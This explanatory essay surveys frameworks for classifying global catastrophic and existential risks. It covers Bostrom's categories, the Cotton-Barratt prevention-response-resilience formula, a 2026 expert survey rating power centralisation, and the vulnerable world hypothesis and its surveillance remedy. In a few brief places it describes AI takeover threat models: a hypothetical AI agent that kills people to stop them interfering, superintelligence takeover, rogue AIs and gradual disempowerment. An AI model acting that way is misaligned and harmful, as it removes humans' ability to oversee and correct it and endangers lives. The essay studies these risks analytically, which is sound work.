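Cremer and Kemp also argue that Bostrom's definition builds in what they call the techno-utopian approach. They identify three beliefs behind it. Transhumanism is the view that exploring enhanced forms of life is valuable. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise total well-being, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, we ought to do whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run.

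Their strongest example is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's scheme this is permanent stagnation, an existential catastrophe like extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect many people would reject the comparison. Their reading of Bostrom is accurate, since he describes the other classes as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

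To show that these beliefs are unusual, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many people outside the association would accept its premises, and that an unpopular moral view may be correct. They worry about relying on a single unrepresentative view when the resulting policies would affect everyone.

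Bostrom has a partial reply, since he had already argued that many moral outlooks condemn existential catastrophes. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to a shared human project that includes justice, knowledge and art. Bostrom also mentions a possible duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These arguments work better against extinction than against stagnation, because people could pursue justice and art for a billion years without approaching technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point to Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, rather than because it would prevent future people from being born. Someone who agreed with her could work as hard as Bostrom to prevent nuclear war but not object if civilisation stagnated peacefully.

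A more practical defence of technological maturity is that a society without advanced technology may not survive. It might be unable to deflect an asteroid, for instance. But the billion-year example assumes that humanity survives.

Cremer and Kemp want to separate research on the causes of global catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They think confusion between these subjects has done harm. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as though it were the chance of extinction.

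Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between global and existential catastrophes. Economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead, so nobody is likely to know which disasters would permanently change humanity's course. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophe by lost expected value, which allows for that uncertainty. But their definition does not specify how large the loss must be, which Cremer and Kemp also criticise.

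The advice to separate the subjects is useful for studying centralisation, even for people who accept Bostrom's values. Researchers can estimate how a world authority would affect the chance of extinction separately from how likely it is to become a tyranny. People who disagree about how bad a tyranny would be can then use the same figures.

### Classifying by pathway

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, broadly accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid. They object that his grid of scope and severity ignores the causes of risks, so it gives little guidance on how existential risks differ from one another. The grid puts an asteroid strike and a nuclear war in the same box because both could cause extinction, although a government would need telescopes to guard against the first and treaties to guard against the second.

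Bostrom's classes do draw attention to catastrophes other than extinction, which schemes based on cause tend to obscure. Researchers can use the two kinds of classification together.

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, describe a scenario by the critical system that breaks down, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. For example, dust from a large asteroid strike spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, causing the food system to collapse. Prevention fails because nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid.

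A catastrophe can spread by natural means, such as wind and ocean currents, or through human networks, such as air travel and the internet. It can also spread through "replicators", which copy themselves. A pandemic combines a biological replicator with a transport network, and a computer worm combines a digital one with the internet. Ideas and designs can spread too, which may give a person working at home the means to make a pathogen.

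This scheme helps find measures that work against several dangers. Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all darken the sky for years, so a way to produce food without sunlight would be useful after any of them. Avin and colleagues caution that a measure with several uses does not automatically deserve priority, since its cost and effectiveness also matter.

The same scenario can also need different remedies depending on what caused it. One pandemic might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a laboratory let a virus escape. Avin and colleagues blame the Fukushima nuclear accident on an arrangement in which the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. A single body controlled the technology but had poor incentives to make it safe.

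Liu and colleagues borrow their scheme from the study of natural disasters and write existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the external source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness in human society, and exposure is the point where the two meet. An earthquake becomes a disaster if people have built in an earthquake zone and their buildings cannot withstand it. The multiplication is schematic, and Liu and colleagues assign no numbers to the three factors.

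The "boring apocalypses" of the title are slow collapses in which no single hazard is large enough to destroy civilisation. A fragile society might succumb to a shock that a sturdier one would survive. Liu and colleagues worry that governments will pay for a simple technical fix to a spectacular hazard and consider the problem solved, without addressing the underlying fragility.

They group vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as the need for food. Others result from a failure to act, from careless action or from deliberate choice. They attribute centralised and uniform electricity grids, which a solar flare might disable, to careless action. Their example of a deliberate vulnerability is a nuclear force that combines central launch authority, fallible warning systems and a readiness to fire on warning. The state accepts some danger of accidental war for the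 sake of deterrence.

They also describe how one tool could affect several risks at once. AI surveillance might help the authorities stop someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian regime identify exactly whom to repress. And it might reveal the location of nuclear weapons that their owners thought were hidden, which would make deterrence less stable.

The breadth of this scheme is also a drawback. Its examples range from greeting customs that spread disease to a possible change in the laws of physics, which makes it hard to tell what to fix first. Liu and colleagues admit that the added complexity makes it harder to frame a response, and that attempts to remove vulnerabilities may create new ones.

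### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask how a disaster starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. They call the defences at these three stages prevention, response and resilience.

A catastrophe may have a natural or human origin. If few people cause it, they may have failed to foresee the danger, had an accident they knew was possible, or attacked deliberately. If very many people cause it, they may be unaware of the damage, as people once were with fossil fuels. They may also know about the damage but fail to cooperate, or they may be at war.

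Some disasters, such as asteroid impacts, are already huge by the time anyone can respond. Others, such as epidemics, cascade through many moderate steps. "Leverage" risks fall in between, with one or a few steps that multiply the damage enormously. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think leverage is more common in technological or social systems "designed to concentrate power or control" than in nature. For instance, a few people in a chain of command can start a nuclear war.

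To cause extinction, a global catastrophe must then overcome humanity's resilience. It may reach people directly because it is everywhere, because they carry it with them, or because some agent hunts down the survivors. Or it may ruin the environment or destroy an ability that humanity needs in the long run. The paper classifies five examples.

| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
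| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | People carry it everywhere |
| An asteroid causes an impact winter | Natural | Large from the start | Ruined habitat |
| A false alarm causes nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Ruined habitat |
| A proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Lost capability |
| An AI agent kills people to stop them interfering | Unforeseen | Leverage | Deliberate pursuit |

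Classifying nuclear wars by cause is more informative than having one entry for "nuclear war". For example, better warning systems might prevent a war that begins with a false alarm, but they would do little to stop a proxy war from escalating.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction within some period as

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Since *g* and *e* are each conditional on the previous stage, the formula does not assume that the stages are independent.

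Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%. The probability of extinction is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, but equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. Cutting *c* by two points lowers the result to 0.08%, while the same cut lowers it to 0.09% for *g* and 0.06% for *e*. The effect is largest for *e* because it is the smallest factor, and two points is two-fifths of it.

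Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times we could afford to halve each probability. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and there may be no way to reduce it, so the money should go to deflection and food supplies. For most risks they expect diminishing returns at every stage, so a large enough budget should cover all three.

Their calculation leaves out interactions between the defences. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the disease but also delay research on a treatment. The formula also covers only extinction, and they say other existential risks are beyond the paper's scope.

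### What centralisation does at each stage

Centralisation can change *c*, *g* and *e* by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. The table below compares ten laboratories holding a dangerous pathogen with one, and ten separate versions of the control software running the world's power grids with one. The figures are again invented. Each of the ten laboratories or versions has the same independent 1% annual chance of failure as the ten sites considered earlier.

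| Arrangement | Disaster starts (*c*) | Becomes global (*g*) | Leads to extinction (*e*) | Product (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen, ten laboratories | 9.6% | 20% | 5% | 0.096% |
| Pathogen, one laboratory | 1% | 20% | 5% | 0.010% |
| Software, ten versions | 9.6% | 2% | 5% | 0.010% |
| Software, one version | 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.025% |

Restricting the pathogen to one laboratory cuts the risk of extinction by a factor of almost ten. The virus spreads between people the same way whichever laboratory it came from, so *g* does not change.

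Moving to a single version of the software also makes a failure almost ten times less likely. But a failure in the only version can affect the whole world, rather than just the part that uses one of ten versions. With these numbers, the total risk rises by a factor of about 2.6. The single version would be safer only if *g* stayed below about 19%. Its supplier might keep *g* that low by, for example, installing updates in one region at a time or keeping manual controls.

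Centralisation may also affect *e*. If the survivors of a disaster need the same network that has failed, recovery will be harder. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that growing specialisation and global interdependence may weaken resilience in this way. But a central authority might be better at organising shelters and food stores, or at coordinating a response before the damage becomes global.

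The formula could apply to a permanent dictatorship if *c* stood for a seizure of power somewhere, *g* for its extension to the whole world, and *e* for the regime becoming impossible to remove. A world of many states offers more opportunities for a coup, but the other states stand in the way of global rule. A world government would be the only government to seize, but anyone who seized it would already have global rule, the second stage.

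### Decisive and accumulative risk

Classifications of AI risk often mix dangers from concentration with dangers from competition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several classifications. One has the headings misalignment, single point of failure (too much dependence on one thing) and overreliance. Another is divided into malicious use, an AI race (too many independent competitors), organisational risks and rogue AIs.

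The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh instead distinguishes risks by timing in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A *decisive* risk leads to catastrophe through an abrupt and overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption. Each harm may be survivable alone, but together they weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

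Accumulated damage can raise all the factors in the three-stage formula together. If *c*, *g* and *e* in the first example each rise by half, the probability of extinction goes from 0.1% to about 0.34%, although no new hazard has appeared. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken the defences in this way "risk factors". They illustrate the effect with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, which became too congested to use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

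The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test because societies may repair damage as well as accumulate it. To show that present harms are adding up to a collapse, we would need evidence that institutions are losing their ability to recover, not just a list of the harms. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces their labour and decisions, is hard to test for the same reason.

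The distinction matters to the dispute about centralisation because centralising could lower the risk of a decisive catastrophe but raise the risk of an accumulative one. A central authority may be able to stop one reckless project, but its surveillance could be among the harms that accumulate.

### Concentrated power in the classifications of 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats "power centralization" as one of 24 categories of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 experts completing all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters.

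For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and then assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5), no new precautions | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
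|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel therefore gave power centralisation and unrestrained competition similar chances of leading to catastrophe without new precautions. The 95% confidence intervals, about 12–25% for power centralisation and 12–22% for competition, overlap too much to show which is worse. Precautions seemed more likely to help with competition than with power centralisation. One expert thought power centralisation would persist because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

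The 18% is an estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm, not of existential risk. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Bostrom and Ćirković suggested a threshold for a *global* catastrophe that was ten times higher for deaths and a hundred times higher for financial damage. Less tangible harms counted as well, including a global collapse of democracy or "authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues admit may be far worse than a million deaths. The category also covers unfair distribution of the benefits of AI, so some experts may have been thinking of a world dictatorship and others of a costly rise in inequality.

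Experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, giving sharply different probabilities to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say the lack of historical frequencies worsened this disagreement for some risks, including power centralisation. They add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do.

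The panel gave most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A good argument for this is that a safeguard built into a widely used model can prevent many kinds of harm at once. But tighter control by a few developers and regulators might add to the concentration of power that the panel feared.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine how a failure could lead, step by step, to human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse or permanent human disempowerment. Disempowered people might remain numerous and prosperous but lose all meaningful influence over the future, with no realistic way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki do not use technological maturity to judge whether civilisation has recovered from collapse, so they avoid part of Cremer and Kemp's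 objection. They acknowledge that they still need a value judgement to decide which kinds of human influence matter.

Sienicki and Sienicki add the probabilities of two routes to the three permanent outcomes, one that passes through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one that does not. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 2%, and the chance that it then leads to one of these outcomes is 5%. That route contributes 0.1%. If there is also a 0.3% chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total is 0.4%, and a search for disasters would miss three-quarters of it. These numbers are only an illustration, as Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates.

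They list concentration of power among the possible pathways, alongside infrastructure failure, military escalation and others. In their view, concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who claims that it will has to explain how the concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. If one company controlled the leading AI system, for example, a full argument for permanent disempowerment would have to explain why regulators, courts, competitors and voters all failed to restrain it, and why none could do so later. They do not consider wide diffusion automatically safe either, because powerful capabilities may be hard to monitor and govern once many people have them.

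## When many people hold a destructive technology

Restricting access to a technology makes most sense if a single person could use it to cause a catastrophe. The threat of prison deters most would-be murderers but not all, so the more people who hold such a technology, the more likely someone is to use it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) develops this worry into a general theory of how inventions could devastate civilisation. Its most drastic remedy is constant surveillance of everyone on Earth, and much of the criticism of the paper concerns that remedy rather than the theory.

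### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

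To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In his scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method in the 1930s. If Szilard keeps his reason for concern to himself, his colleagues will probably go on publishing related work, but if he explains it, he spreads the idea. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the ban would prompt people to guess the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. The authorities also could not collect every piece of glass and every battery. Even in the version he calls optimistic, Bostrom expects many cities to be lost.

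The vulnerable world hypothesis says that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, has three features:

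- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest. A few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

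"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything equally bad. In a population of about eight billion, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. That is more than twice the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss lasted only a few years.

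Humanity might well recover from devastation on this scale, so the hypothesis is about global catastrophe and not necessarily existential risk. Bostrom also mentions a version restricted to existential catastrophe, but he chose the lower threshold because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

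### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could lead to devastation. Restricting access would help a great deal with Type 1 and much less with the others.

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Bostrom's example | What restricting access would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people who want destruction | "Easy nukes" | Help greatly, if the restriction holds |
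| 2a | Powerful actors with strong incentives | "Safe first strike" | Help little, as few actors have the technology anyway |
| 2b | A great many people, each doing slight damage | "Worse global warming" | Help only if it excludes a large share of users |
| 0 | Responsible people, by accident | "Surprising strangelets" | Help little, as one user is enough |

A Type 1 technology may be extremely easy to use and moderately destructive, or moderately easy to use and extremely destructive. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if it is a single small nuclear bomb, but he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if it is a disease that could kill billions after one release.

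In a Type 2a case, the danger comes from incentives that would tempt ordinary leaders to use a destructive technology. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Bostrom asks what would have happened if missiles had been easier to destroy on the ground and launches harder to detect. The side that struck first would have survived largely intact, so each would have had reason to attack out of fear of the other. This danger would have existed even with only two states holding the weapons. If each of two states has an independent 5% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of an attack is almost 10%. A hundred thousand individuals would pose about the same danger if each had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking.

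To illustrate Type 2b, Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faced 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause that much warming, and none would need to intend harm. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% of annual income might tempt half of humanity to act this way. Keeping the technology from a few suspicious people would not prevent the warming. The remedy is a rule that binds nearly everyone, and governments could enforce it after violations occur, since emissions take time to reach dangerous levels.

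The Type 0 example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis might contain a hidden error. The experimenters would go ahead even in a perfectly coordinated world, because they would expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. Limiting the experiment to one laboratory would not help if the first attempt was fatal. It could help if a cautious laboratory noticed the danger in time and no careless one could run the experiment afterwards.

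### How much a restriction has to exclude

Suppose one holder in a million would use a technology destructively. If the holders decide independently, the any-failure formula from the first section gives these results.

| Holders | Expected number of attackers | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | practically 100% |

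Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one in a million people would use such a weapon and could not be deterred by punishment.

The necessary limit on access depends on how much damage one attacker can do. If each attacker can destroy one city, a million holders would probably destroy one or two cities at most. That would be horrific but far short of devastation as Bostrom defines it, so a limit of a million holders might be enough for this weapon. If one attacker can start a pandemic that kills billions, the same limit leaves a 63% chance of devastation. Most people would find even ten thousand holders too many, unless careful vetting made them much less dangerous than the average person.

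We don't know in advance how many attackers a new technology would need to cause devastation. Bostrom suggests that each order of magnitude is about equally likely, so one attacker might be enough, or it might take ten, a hundred or a thousand. On that assumption, he concludes that halving the number of people who want destruction would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. With 8,000 potential attackers, for example, halving their number would help only if devastation required between 4,000 and 8,000 of them, which is about 8% of the range on a logarithmic scale.

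The same reasoning applies to access. Keeping a technology from half the world's population would remove about 8% of the risk, while limiting it to eight million people, a thousandth of the population, would remove about 77%. A mild restriction may therefore disadvantage billions of people while reducing the risk only slightly.

### Well-meaning people who misjudge

Wide access can be dangerous even if nobody is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a certain step alone, and each will do so if they judge it beneficial. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even the most optimistic member alone overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial.

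In one hypothetical example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and cools the climate for the whole world. In a real case, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. A landowner named Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and the rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

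The any-failure formula applies here too, with *p* as the chance that an actor wrongly judges a harmful step to be good. If *p* is 5%, the chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is 23% with five actors and 64% with twenty. The paper's example has a higher error rate of about 16%, because it assumes that the true value of the step is −1 and that each actor's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. At that rate, the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead is about 50%.

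The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If all twenty relied on the same study, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a mistake would stay at 5%. Real groups usually fall in between, because their members read some of the same evidence but interpret it differently.

Reducing the number of people who have the technology is only one solution. If the five actors agreed to let one of them decide, the chance of a mistake would fall from 23% to 5%. Bostrom and colleagues use the tallest member as a deliberately arbitrary choice. A majority vote would lower the chance to about 0.1% if errors were independent, since at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake. All five would keep their access but share control. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next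 year could agree on safety guidelines.

Actors who cannot communicate can protect themselves by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two actors, and to 1 standard deviation with four.

The curse also applies when any member of a group can block a good initiative. If each of five governments can veto a beneficial treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them will veto it. A world authority with many independent safeguards against abuse would therefore be slow to act in an emergency.

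One objection is that progress has often depended on people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the defiance that turned out well and forget the rest. They also suggest that a vote could include outsiders affected by the decision, who might have supported Ellsberg. But they accept that past societies may have been too deferential, in which case the curse may have done more good than harm. Their argument is most persuasive where a mistake would be irreversible and worldwide, which was not true of Ellsberg's leak.

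If an AI model has a dangerous ability, publishing its weights can give that ability to many people, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Once several developers have models with the same dangerous ability, the least worried of them can make it available to everyone. The others can keep their weights secret, but that only delays wide access until a developer who publishes catches up. The delay may still be valuable if people use it to prepare.

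### From monitored suppliers to universal surveillance

Bostrom considers four general responses to a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He rejects a complete halt to technology, which would amount to permanent stagnation. He favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing motives could help with Type 2a, where making a few governments more peaceful might be enough. It would do little for Type 1, because a single remaining attacker might be able to cause a catastrophe.

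He also discusses narrower restrictions on access, especially in biotechnology. Governments could have a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA for everyone else, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. They could also license amateur work, track important equipment and check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories. These measures would be far less intrusive than watching the whole population. They would work best in the first years of a dangerous technology, while it still required expertise and special equipment.

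Such measures have gaps. Rules differ between countries, so a determined person could look for the country with the weakest ones. Bostrom adds that existing controls on biology focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although information and techniques are increasingly the greater concern. Attempts to restrict knowledge have a poor record. American agencies failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s, and a public argument over whether to publish some bird flu research drew more attention to it. Bostrom points out, however, that we might never hear about attempts that succeeded. A few monitored suppliers would also be shared infrastructure, so the failure of one would affect many laboratories.

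If the materials are widely available and the method is public, restricting access will not work, and the authorities would have to stop people from using what they already have. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, where software looks for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police.

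He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of the system's cost. He thinks that at that price the system might even save money by reducing ordinary crime.

Policing would have to be extremely reliable to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose 8,000 people each try once to start a pandemic that could kill billions. If the police stop 99.99% of the attempts, there is still about a 55% chance that at least one succeeds. For that chance to fall to 1%, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

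False alarms are just as serious a problem. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. But a system that wrongly accused one person in a thousand would jail eight million.

Policing within countries would not be enough either. If one malicious act anywhere could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom concludes that the world would need an authority that could force such a state to monitor its citizens, however much it valued their privacy. This authority could also forbid states from attacking each other with Type 2a technologies. Surveillance alone might make conflicts between states worse, since governments with tighter control over their own people have fought some of the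 bloodiest wars.

The proposal is harder to dismiss because a worldwide system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", and that building it would involve some risk even if nobody intended to activate it. The designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use, but by the logic of the unilateralist's curse, each extra veto would make it more likely that somebody blocked a necessary response.

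### The price of a world authority

Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives us a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not conclude that we should, because other reasons may outweigh it. He warns that better social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion, and that ubiquitous surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, people might never be allowed to try an alternative. A later section considers how long such a regime could last.

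Bostrom's threshold for devastation is low, so preventing it could matter less than avoiding a permanent tyranny. Suppose, using invented numbers, that surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2%, and that humanity would fail to recover from one devastation in ten. Existential risk from devastation would fall by 0.8 percentage points. If surveillance also raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by one point, total existential risk would rise by 0.2 points. Someone could therefore accept the whole vulnerable world hypothesis and still reject surveillance as the remedy.

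### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology world were warning that small groups could do more and more damage, but Hanson had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, poisons, germs, computer hacking or anything else they listed. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by an index of lethality. Nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles scored about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

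This is good evidence against the view that the danger has been rising steadily, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which might come without any trend beforehand. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), for example, describes an imaginary planet covered in magnesium dust, with an atmosphere that smothers ordinary fires. Its inhabitants would have almost no experience of fire and no reason to fear it. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the planet, and their records of past fires would have given them no warning.

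Still, an imaginary planet doesn't show that our own is vulnerable. The Friendly World Hypothesis, Nielsen's name for the rough opposite of Bostrom's view, is that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen believed something like this for most of his life and now takes both possibilities seriously. He thinks much disagreement about existential risk arises because some people assume one and some the other.

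Hanson also objected to basing policy on extreme cases. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and it is hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against those it might cause. Bostrom had said little about the disadvantages of stronger governance because they were already well known. Hanson answered that anyone who looks for new advantages should also look for new disadvantages. That seems right to us, particularly for an unprecedented surveillance system.

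### Could the remedy make things worse?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković argues that oppression helps to create the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites an alien civilisation to invade the Earth. If surveillance gradually turned into totalitarianism, it might produce more people like her, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

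How much this effect matters depends on how well the surveillance works. A system that stopped half of all attacks would do no good if it doubled the number of attackers, while one that stopped 99% would still help unless it multiplied them by a hundred. The argument is therefore strongest against partial surveillance, which is also the kind governments are most likely to build. However, Ćirković relies mainly on a novel and scholars of totalitarianism, and offers no measurement of how many potential attackers oppression creates.

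He also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, much as strategy games show players which inventions lead to which. Researchers could then identify the black balls and avoid them. But the map would also help anyone looking for a dangerous technology. Bostrom notes more generally that assessing risks can spread dangerous information. Access to the map might need to be restricted too.

Other critics ask who would run a system of global security, and for whom. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, warns that treating threats to humanity as questions of national security could make them worse. He proposes making the protection of humankind the aim of security policy instead. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome the attempt but doubt that a new aim would change how security institutions behave. They argue that somebody has to speak for humanity, and a powerful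 group could present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but powers against a risk could continue indefinitely because some risk will always remain.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower would be enough to address the vulnerability it describes, provided that superpower could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. This might prevent a pandemic, but it gives some grounds for concern because the other countries would have no say in what counted as an emergency.

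David Manheim objects that policing addresses only some of the ways technology could bring down civilisation. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, he adds a fifth possibility to Bostrom's four, in which no single technology is enough to destroy civilisation. Instead, useful technologies accumulate and come to depend on each other until an ordinary shock can cause a general collapse. Nobody has to intend this, so the police would have no plotter to catch. Manheim thinks that global governance and limits on technological development could still help, along with research into sturdier technologies. If he is right, concentrating dangerous technologies in a few places might make the world safer from attack but more exposed to breakdown.

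### Building defences instead

People can also try to make attacks less harmful, rather than limit who can carry them out. Better air filters and faster detection of outbreaks would help against an engineered disease, however many people could make it. They would also help against natural diseases, and they would not require surveillance. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes once people can protect themselves at a reasonable cost.

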